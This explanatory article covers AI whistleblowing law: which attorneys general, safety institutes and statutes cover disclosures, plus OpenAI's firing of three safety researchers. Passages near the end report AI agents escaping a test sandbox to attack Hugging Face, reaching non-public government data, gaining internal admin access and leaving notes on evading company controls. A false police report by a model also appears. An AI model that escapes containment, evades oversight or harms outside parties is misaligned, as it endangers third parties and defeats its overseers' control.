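# Attorneys general and AI safety institutes as recipients of AI risk disclosures

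## What is an AI risk disclosure, and who can receive one?

An AI risk disclosure is information about a danger or a breach of the law that a person working for or with an AI developer gives to someone able to act on it. The person might be a researcher at a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or a contractor hired to look for weaknesses in its models. The recipient can be inside the company, such as a manager or board member, or in government. In government, attorneys general enforce the law by investigating and suing, while AI safety institutes test AI models and report their findings. The American and British institutes work by agreement with the companies. The European Union has combined testing and enforcement in one body, the AI Office.

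Many disclosures concern a frontier model, which in everyday use means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators need a definition that is easier to measure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (a research organisation, not a government institute), identified only two developers publicly known to have exceeded that threshold, OpenAI and xAI, so the legal term was then much narrower than the everyday one.

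A model evaluation tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators set the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and score the results. The British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), calls for evaluations of capabilities that would help someone misuse a model, harm to society, the security of the system, and tendencies that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators. It also says that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a model can do, and that the institute's tests will not certify any system as safe.

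A typical disclosure might be that an evaluation went badly and managers kept quiet about it, or that a safeguard the company advertises does not work. A safeguard is a measure a developer takes to keep people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or protecting its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Jailbreaking is the use of clever prompts to get around a model's safeguards.

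### Insider disclosures and company incident reports

A disclosure differs from the incident report that a company must file, and California's SB 53 provides for both. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a frontier model that injures someone, must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Staff who handle the risk of such incidents, and who have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, can make a disclosure to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate against them.

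The company decides what goes into an incident report, and it usually has to file one only after someone has been harmed. An exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. An insider can speak earlier, and can also reveal that the company failed to file a report or filed a misleading one, information that no incident report will contain.

### Protection, channel and response

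Protection forbids the employer from punishing the person who made the report. A channel is a way to send the report to the recipient, such as a hotline or a web portal. People who discuss whistleblowing often fail to distinguish these two from whether the recipient acts on the report.

In California, a channel for reports, legal protection for the person reporting, and a duty to review the reports do not always go together. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal, linked from its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, that takes incident reports from developers and any member of the public. But SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient for warnings about catastrophic risk, so an employee who uses the portal to report something lawful but dangerous gets no protection from that part of the statute. The office must review reports from developers,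 but reviewing those from the public is optional.

SB 53 protects disclosures to "a federal authority" without defining the phrase. CAISI, the US institute, seems to qualify, but its official page does not list taking reports from employees of AI companies among its tasks.

A safety employee who reports a risk to California's attorney general is protected and can use a hotline, but what happens after the report is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks either.

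### Dangers that break no law

In May 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose their vested equity. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

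A few weeks later, on 4 June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. In return, they accepted that once an adequate process existed, employees should try it before going public. The letter does not name the independent organisation or say what it should do with a warning that a regulator could not use.

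The lawyers Bullock and Arnold give an example of dangerous conduct that may be legal. A company trains a new model, and a routine internal evaluation shows that, with a little jailbreaking, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Competitors are close behind. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain that the company has done anything illegal before one happens.

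SB 53, which became law a few months after they wrote, changes part of the answer. It prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the statute counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, so tens of millions of dollars in damage would not meet the financial threshold.

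During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. The federal statute that covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government workers, and most state laws, with the exception of New York's, protect only reports of illegal conduct. A Senate bill from May 2025 would extend protection for warnings of danger to workers at AI companies, but it had not become law as of August 2026.

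Tying protection to illegality has some merit, because whether a law was broken is a more definite question than whether something is dangerous, and a claim of "danger" can rest on a grudge or a guess. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee hand trade secrets to a competitor with impunity. They support the Senate bill partly because it limits who can receive a disclosure. It would protect employees who go to appropriate government officials or to people inside the company, but not those who go to the press.

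A report of a lawful danger demands more of the official who receives it than a report of a breach does. To assess a reported breach, the official compares conduct with a rule, which is ordinary work for a lawyer. When the danger is lawful, there is no rule to apply, so the official must first find out whether the danger is real, perhaps by testing the model, and then look for a way to reduce it. An attorney general's office may lack the engineers for the first step, while an institute may be able to confirm the danger but have no authority to order anyone to reduce it.

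### What an attorney general is

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. Every state has one, as do the District of Columbia and five territories, for a total of 56. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming. In Maine the legislature chooses by secret ballot, and in Tennessee the state supreme court chooses.

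The office of attorney general varies from state to state. According to the association's guide, *What Attorneys General Do*, attorneys general advise state agencies, represent the state in court, bring civil suits on its behalf, and handle criminal appeals and serious statewide prosecutions. They also act as public advocates in fields such as consumer protection and antitrust. The association does not list AI as a separate field among the main ones, so a case about a dangerous model would probably have to be brought under one of the older fields.

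An attorney general represents the state and its residents collectively and does not give legal advice to individuals, so an employee who calls the office with a warning does not become its client.

The US Attorney General is a different official, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The US Attorney General heads the federal Department of Justice and is the federal government's chief law enforcement officer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Office of the Attorney General* page traces the post to the Judiciary Act of 1789. State attorneys general do not work for the US Attorney General. In SB 53, "the Attorney General" means California's, and the federal one would presumably count as "a federal authority".

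### The institutes and the EU AI Office

The UK government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce, and described it as the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest. According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator" and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's ideas for sharing information included a process for academics and the public to report harms and another for companies to disclose information about their systems, but did not mention employees acting on their own. In February 2025 the minister then responsible renamed the body the AI Security Institute, which Kyle (2025) thought better matched its work on risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The institute, now usually abbreviated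 to UK AISI, remains a research organisation inside the same department. The AI Security Institute reports that it has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year.

President Biden established the US AI Safety Institute, also in November 2023, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. It is housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On 3 June 2025, the department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The department wanted CAISI to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, to make voluntary agreements with developers, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten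 national security. By October 2026, NIST's official page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the old abbreviation still appeared in its news items.

The EU AI Office began as a regulator's office. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology. The decision took effect on 21 February, before the EU had adopted the AI Act that the office was to enforce. The office's first tasks included both developing ways to evaluate general-purpose models and investigating possible infringements, with complaints and alerts as one source of evidence. Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate these models, request information from their providers and impose sanctions.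 Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit.

### Four tests of a recipient

A recipient first needs the competence to judge whether a report is right. If an employee reports that a safeguard fails, the recipient needs people who can follow the evidence and, in a doubtful case, repeat the attack, which takes both skill and access to the model. The Institute for Law & AI wants California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services to have specialised expertise available for this purpose.

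Authority is what the recipient may lawfully do about a report it believes, such as demand documents, question witnesses, ask a court for an order, or impose a fine. For many AI warnings, the hard question is whether those powers apply when the company has broken no law.

The recipient must also be able to protect what the report contains. An employee who wants to prove that a model helps with biological weapons may have to include its dangerous answers. Such hazardous information is unclassified but harmful if it spreads, so it needs careful storage and few readers. Classified information needs readers with a security clearance, an official decision that a person may see material up to a stated level. Even an ordinary report can contain trade secrets and the name of an employee who could lose their job if identified, so it matters whether public-records law requires its release. SB 53 exempts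 reports from safety staff from California's public-records law.

A recipient is independent if neither the developer nor a politician can quietly decide what happens to the report. An elected attorney general has to think about voters and the next campaign, and a body inside a ministry answers to a minister. An institute that tests models by agreement has an added difficulty, because it gets early access, and therefore much of its competence, from the same companies that would be accused in a disclosure.

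## Which recipients do current laws name?

A law against retaliation protects an employee only if the warning goes to a recipient the law covers. An engineer who sends a memo about a dangerous model to California's attorney general can be protected, but can be fired for sending the same memo to a nonprofit. Legislators mostly had regulators and prosecutors in mind when they listed the recipients, so AI safety institutes have to qualify under a general phrase such as "a federal authority", and it is not always clear that they do.

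### California

Section 1102.5 is the older of two relevant provisions in California's Labor Code and applies to employees in every industry. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer is breaking the law can report it to "a government or law enforcement agency", to a superior, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not list particular agencies, so an employee can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, the Office of Emergency Services or CAISI, which is a government agency even though it has no regulatory role.

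The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) added Section 1107.1, which also covers dangers that break no law, but protects fewer people and names fewer recipients. It protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That person may tell "the Attorney General, a federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the issue. The company may not block these disclosures by contract, so a non-disclosure agreement cannot stop a safety researcher from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk.

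It is unclear who is covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading might cover only the team that handles catastrophic risk. Contractors fall outside both sections unless they can persuade a court that they are employees. AI companies often hire contractors to attack and test their models, so some of the people most likely to find a dangerous capability have no recipient in California to whom they can report it with legal protection.

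Suppose an engineer on a developer's billing team finds a test report showing that a model gives expert help with a nerve agent. The company has followed its published safety framework and made no false statements, so it has probably broken no law. The engineer is also not responsible for such risks, so neither section protects a warning to anyone. A safety researcher who found the same report would be protected in taking it to the attorney general. If the engineer instead learned that the company had hidden an incident it was required to report, section 1102.5 would protect a disclosure to any government agency.

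SB 53 also splits the information between two offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and, normally every three months, large developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The attorney general does not receive these summaries, yet a safety researcher who thinks one omits a lawful but catastrophic danger is supposed to tell the attorney general.

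Splitting the reports between two offices makes some sense. An emergency office prepares for disasters, while an insider's report is often an accusation, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act. But someone has to compare what the two offices receive. The act allows, but does not require, either office to pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to "appropriate state agencies". That permission does not mention the quarterly summaries, which the emergency office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

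The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general is supposed to refer calls to the state's whistleblower hotline to the appropriate government authority for review. It is hard to say which authority that would be if the caller is worried about a danger that breaks no law.

#### Is CAISI "a federal authority"?

SB 53 does not define the phrase, so a company defending against a retaliation claim could argue that an "authority" must have legal power over the matter. The act uses the word in roughly that sense elsewhere, where it requires a company to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death to an authority, "including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction". Under that reading, disclosures to CAISI might not be protected, because CAISI has no jurisdiction over developers.

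The broader reading is more convincing. The Institute for Law & AI found that no federal body has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If that is right, the phrase, read narrowly, would cover almost no recipients for the warnings that section 1107.1 added. The California Legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Protecting a safety researcher who tells the federal government's model testers about a dangerous model fits those purposes well.

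Still, an employee who relies on the broader reading risks a court rejecting it. A safer route is to report to the attorney general and ask that office to forward the report. SB 53 lets the attorney general send covered employees' reports to "the federal government", a term that must include CAISI. The attorney general must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The employee cannot control whether or when CAISI sees the report, but the first disclosure goes to a recipient the statute names.

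### New York and Illinois

On 17 September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people working at AI companies to report dangerous practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports. Her alert named no company or investigation, according to a local news report, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

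Accounts of the alert differ on whether it invites warnings about lawful dangers. That report describes "unsafe or illegal practices", which would include them. Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI* quotes the office as asking about "unsafe and illegal conduct", and James as addressing people who know of technologies "that are violating the law". The laws she cited also suggest a focus on illegal conduct. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists among them New York's data-security statute, the SHIELD Act, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with hacking. The office will presumably read a warning about a lawful danger, but the alert gives little reason to expect it to act on one.

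The protection for people who use the portal comes from section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which protects someone who tells a "public body" about a practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers current and former employees and many independent contractors. The danger does not have to be catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI points out that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

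The definition of "public body" includes federal, state and local agencies, so the Californian argument over the word "authority" does not arise. A model tester in Manhattan could warn either James or CAISI about a danger that breaks no law. The worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public and a reasonable fear that the employer will destroy evidence.

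A worker in San Francisco can also use James's portal, but would normally depend on California law for protection. If the report is about a violation, section 1102.5 should protect it, because James's office is a law enforcement agency. If the report is about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, section 1107.1 names California's attorney general and federal authorities, and James is neither. James is therefore a doubtful choice for a California safety researcher whose employer has broken no law, even though she has invited AI workers to come forward more publicly than any other state official.

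From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly. It authorises the attorney general to sue those that do not. An employee who knows that the company concealed an incident will then be able to report a breach of the law, rather than only warn of a danger. On 17 November, Attorney General James announced that she had set up a unit to lead the enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

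Illinois has its own law on frontier developers, SB 315, which the law firm Crowell & Moring groups with the Californian and New York statutes as part of a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. Those reporting duties fall mainly on companies. An individual employee has clearer protection under the general Illinois Whistleblower Act, which legislators broadened from January 2025. The act now protects employees who tell a government or law enforcement agency about a practice that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is lawful. The wording is close to New York's and broad enough to include both the Illinois attorney general and CAISI.

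### The federal bills

The Senate bill that Bullock and Arnold support is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025. It would protect disclosures about two kinds of problem. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the first, an "AI security vulnerability", as a failure that could let someone, including a foreign power, steal or hack AI technology. The second, an "AI violation", covers breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger.

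The bill as introduced lists regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US Attorney General, and members and committees of Congress as government recipients. Within the company, an employee could also tell a supervisor or someone else with the power to investigate. The original text could not have named CAISI, because the Commerce Department created it under that name 19 days after Grassley introduced the bill. An employee who told CAISI would have to argue that a body with no regulatory powers counts as a regulator under the bill. Telling a senator on the relevant committee would be legally safer, but the senator would be less able to test the model.

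In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but according to Legal 500 the original bill already covered them. If the amendment copied the original list of recipients, CAISI's position would remain unclear.

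The third proposal was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It also contained whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was then divided among the House committees, and the safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

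None of these offered settled protection by December 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block, and Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still circulating possible additions to the defence bill, and that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

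A federal law could also remove protection workers already have. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the House bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Under the version Trahan was reworking in November, federal law would override only less stringent state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced SB 53 and protected reports only to regulators, a California safety researcher could lose the right to warn the state attorney general about a danger that breaks no law. The list of recipients in the final text therefore matters as much as the definition of danger.

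### The United Kingdom

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not involve a breach of law or threaten 50 casualties. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show such a danger, or another listed wrong such as a crime, and that disclosing it is in the public interest. "Worker" includes agency staff and many contractors.

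The recipient determines what else the worker must show. Telling the employer requires nothing more. A worker who tells a prescribed person, meaning a body that ministers have listed in regulations, must also reasonably believe that the information is "substantially true" and that the matter falls within the area for which that body is listed. The Health and Safety Executive, for example, is listed for dangers to the public from people's work. Members of Parliament are listed for any matter that the list assigns to another body.

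Telling anyone else is harder. The worker must still reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. In the ordinary case one of three further conditions must also hold:

- the worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing;
- the worker reasonably believes that the employer would retaliate against a report to either of them;
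- no prescribed person covers the matter, and the worker reasonably believes that the employer would hide or destroy the evidence if told.

Finally, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal will consider who received it, how serious the problem is and, if the worker had reported the problem before, what was done about it. If the failure is exceptionally serious, the worker need not meet the three conditions but must still show that disclosing it to this recipient was reasonable.

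UK AISI was not on the list of prescribed persons in 2025, so a worker who went to it had to meet these harder tests. Its place inside a government department does little to change this. The act has a separate rule for disclosures to ministers, but it covers only workers whose employers are government appointees, such as the staff of certain public bodies, and not employees of a private company like Google DeepMind.

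Suppose a DeepMind researcher finds that a safeguard against biological misuse fails and tells UK AISI the same afternoon. The researcher may be right about the safeguard and still lose a tribunal case, for lack of evidence that retaliation was likely or that managers would have hidden the results. The case would be much stronger if the researcher had told a manager first and waited for an answer. Choosing UK AISI should count in the researcher's favour, since a tribunal could hardly think it reckless to give a technical warning to the government's testing body, but few people would want to risk their job on that argument.

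The business secretary can amend the list by order, so adding UK AISI would not take an act of Parliament. The list was amended this way in 2026 for the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms and their staff. An order has to name the recipient and describe the matters it covers. The description for UK AISI would need some thought, because "safety of advanced AI models" could mean anything from help making a nerve agent to bad medical advice. The order might also have to name the secretary of state for the institute's department as the recipient, since the institute has no separate legal existence.

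Prescribed persons must publish an annual report on the disclosures they receive, but being listed neither obliges them to investigate nor gives them new powers. The list is mostly regulators and other bodies with some formal oversight role, whereas UK AISI has always insisted that it is not a regulator. This may explain its absence from the list, but it is not a good reason to leave workers with the harder tests. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, runs its own tool for whistleblowers.

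### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the kind of independent expert organisation that the signatories of the 2024 open letter wanted to be able to warn. No American statute discussed above names METR or any similar body as a recipient. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that was partly about their contact with outside evaluators.

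Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company allowed METR to make a limited inquiry and assigned Tomek Korbak to work with it. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Korbak spoke to Greenblatt through OpenAI's messaging system and on the encrypted app Signal. Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni was meanwhile seeking an agreement among AI companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, and he shared a proposal with Greenblatt.

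On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra, and OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

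OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that the dismissals were connected to raising safety concerns, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

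The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets first. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Wang, by contrast, said the company dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake, through access she had asked OpenAI to remove, and had reported it at once.

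Nobody outside the company can tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the researchers shared, and the researchers cannot use messages that have disappeared to clear themselves. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) treats the episode as evidence that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. All three writers advocate for whistleblowers, but the timing they point to is awkward for OpenAI. Two days before the dismissals, its president had signed a White House accord that committed the company to working with an independent outside evaluator.

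Under SB 53, the researchers' protection would depend partly on whom they told. Warnings to their superiors about unreadable models could qualify as protected disclosures if the three were covered employees and had reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the act's catastrophic threshold. If they could show that those warnings contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The act does not protect conversations with METR, because METR is neither a government body nor a colleague. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the act does not protect METR's own evaluators either.

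Staff who deal with evaluators such as METR depend on their employer's permission to share information. Anthropic recently agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, so those employees know what they may share. Hindustan Times quotes Korbak as saying that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules for dealing with auditors. Companies could still change those rules, however. British law would let a worker argue that telling a body like METR was reasonable, but California law does not allow that argument.

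## What can an attorney general do with a report?

Lawyers in an attorney general's office read a report as the possible start of a case. They can pass it to another agency, investigate it themselves, demand documents from the company, negotiate a settlement or sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated OpenAI after its AI agents attacked another company in July 2026, and sued OpenAI in November.

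### From the hotline to a subpoena

An employee can call the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline or use a reporting page on the office's website. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law sets no anonymity or confidentiality requirements for reports to the attorney general.

The employee may never learn what happened to the report, because the attorney general has no duty to keep them informed. Within a large developer, SB 53 requires an internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly briefings to the board.

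The office first has to decide whether the matter belongs to it. If a report says that spies have copied a model's weights, for example, the office might refer it to the FBI. It is more likely to keep a report that a company broke a law the office enforces, and SB 53 gave it several new company duties to enforce. These cover incident reports, public statements and safety frameworks. A company can also break the act by changing its framework without publishing a reason or by releasing a model without the required transparency report. An employee might prove some of these breaches with two documents, such as the published framework and an internal email telling staff to skip one of its tests.

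If a report is credible but incomplete, the office can issue an investigative subpoena, which orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions before anyone has sued it. For example, the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued to OpenAI in August under the state's deceptive trade practices law, contains 16 requests, many of them very broad. One is for every document relating to the July attack or the testing that led to it. Lawyers write requests like that when they do not know which documents exist. A tip about a particular log file or meeting would let them ask about it directly, and would make it harder for the company to hand over only what suited it.

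Another request is for OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The state could find valuable witnesses this way, including people who would never have called a hotline. But OpenAI would have to list its internal critics, who did not choose to take their complaints to law enforcement.

The subpoena also asks about notes that OpenAI's agents apparently left for future versions of themselves, with instructions for getting around the company's controls. Alabama's lawyers took that detail from a Reuters report of 24 July that relied on unnamed sources. If any of those sources worked at OpenAI, inside information reached Alabama through the press, and California's whistleblower laws do not expressly protect disclosures to the press.

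### Settlements and the annual summary

After an investigation, the office can drop the matter, settle or sue. A settlement is usually quicker than a trial and can include commitments that no statute requires.

Bonta already has an agreement with OpenAI about its nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* describes the separate power behind this agreement, which lets the attorney general supervise charitable assets in California and investigate transactions that involve them. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public, and to examine whether the OpenAI Foundation is keeping its commitments. An employee with evidence that it is not could give the office a case that does not require proof that any model is dangerous. The office cannot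 use this power against an ordinary commercial company such as Meta.

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 also requires the attorney general to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

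The first summary may show how many reports the office received, but it might not show whether the office acted on them, because the act does not require it to report outcomes. The act applies to so few companies that even a line such as "three reports about biological weapons" could point to a particular team, so the office will have good reason to publish very little. The summary also does not have to count reports from other employees, such as an engineer outside the safety team who reveals that the company hid an incident.

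### What the office has to prove

To win a penalty under SB 53, the attorney general must show that a large developer broke one of the act's specific duties. A statement breaches the act only if it is materially false or misleading and concerns catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general does not have to prove that the statement caused harm.

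The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Large developers are those with revenue above $500 million a year, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only one company that met the definition, OpenAI. The penalty section does not provide for court orders to change how a company works, so an attorney general who wants such an order has to use older laws.

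California's Unfair Competition Law is much broader. It prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and the office has to prove only one of these. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, including SB 53. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody has relied on the false statement. Unfairness is less clearly defined, and courts often weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. The maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation, but a judge can order the company to stop the practice.

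Private plaintiffs can also sue under this law. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order but no penalties. The groups will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' practices, which an attorney general does not have to show. An attorney general can also issue subpoenas before suing, whereas private plaintiffs normally can't demand documents until the case is under way.

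The third legal basis is public nuisance, which is an interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory polluting a town's air. The office must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, which involves comparing the harm with the social value of the conduct. It doesn't have to show that the conduct breaks any other law. A court can then order whoever is responsible to abate the nuisance, which means ending it or paying to put it right.

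Governments have tried to extend nuisance law to dangerous products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was harmful. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to treat the marketing of opioids as a public nuisance. An AI developer could cite the Oklahoma decision, but it does not bind judges in California.

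### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in what was supposed to be a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. The models powered agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of these agents escaped to the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. The models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face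 rogue hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It made the attack public on 21 July. Further reviews found other incidents, some of them earlier. In June, OpenAI's models had reached non-public data on Australian government websites. On another occasion, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

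Other developers have had similar problems. One incident in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint is a false report to the Philadelphia police, which officials there attributed to an Anthropic model.

### California's case against OpenAI

In September Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The subpoena, sent at the end of the month, was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. In announcing it, the California Attorney General's Office also asked anyone with information about "similar cybersecurity incidents or risks" to get in touch. Because the request mentions risks, it also covers warnings about incidents that have not happened yet. New York's appeal to AI workers earlier that month focused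 more on illegal conduct.

OpenAI responded that it looked forward to giving the office information. A spokesperson said the company had strengthened its safeguards, notified the affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

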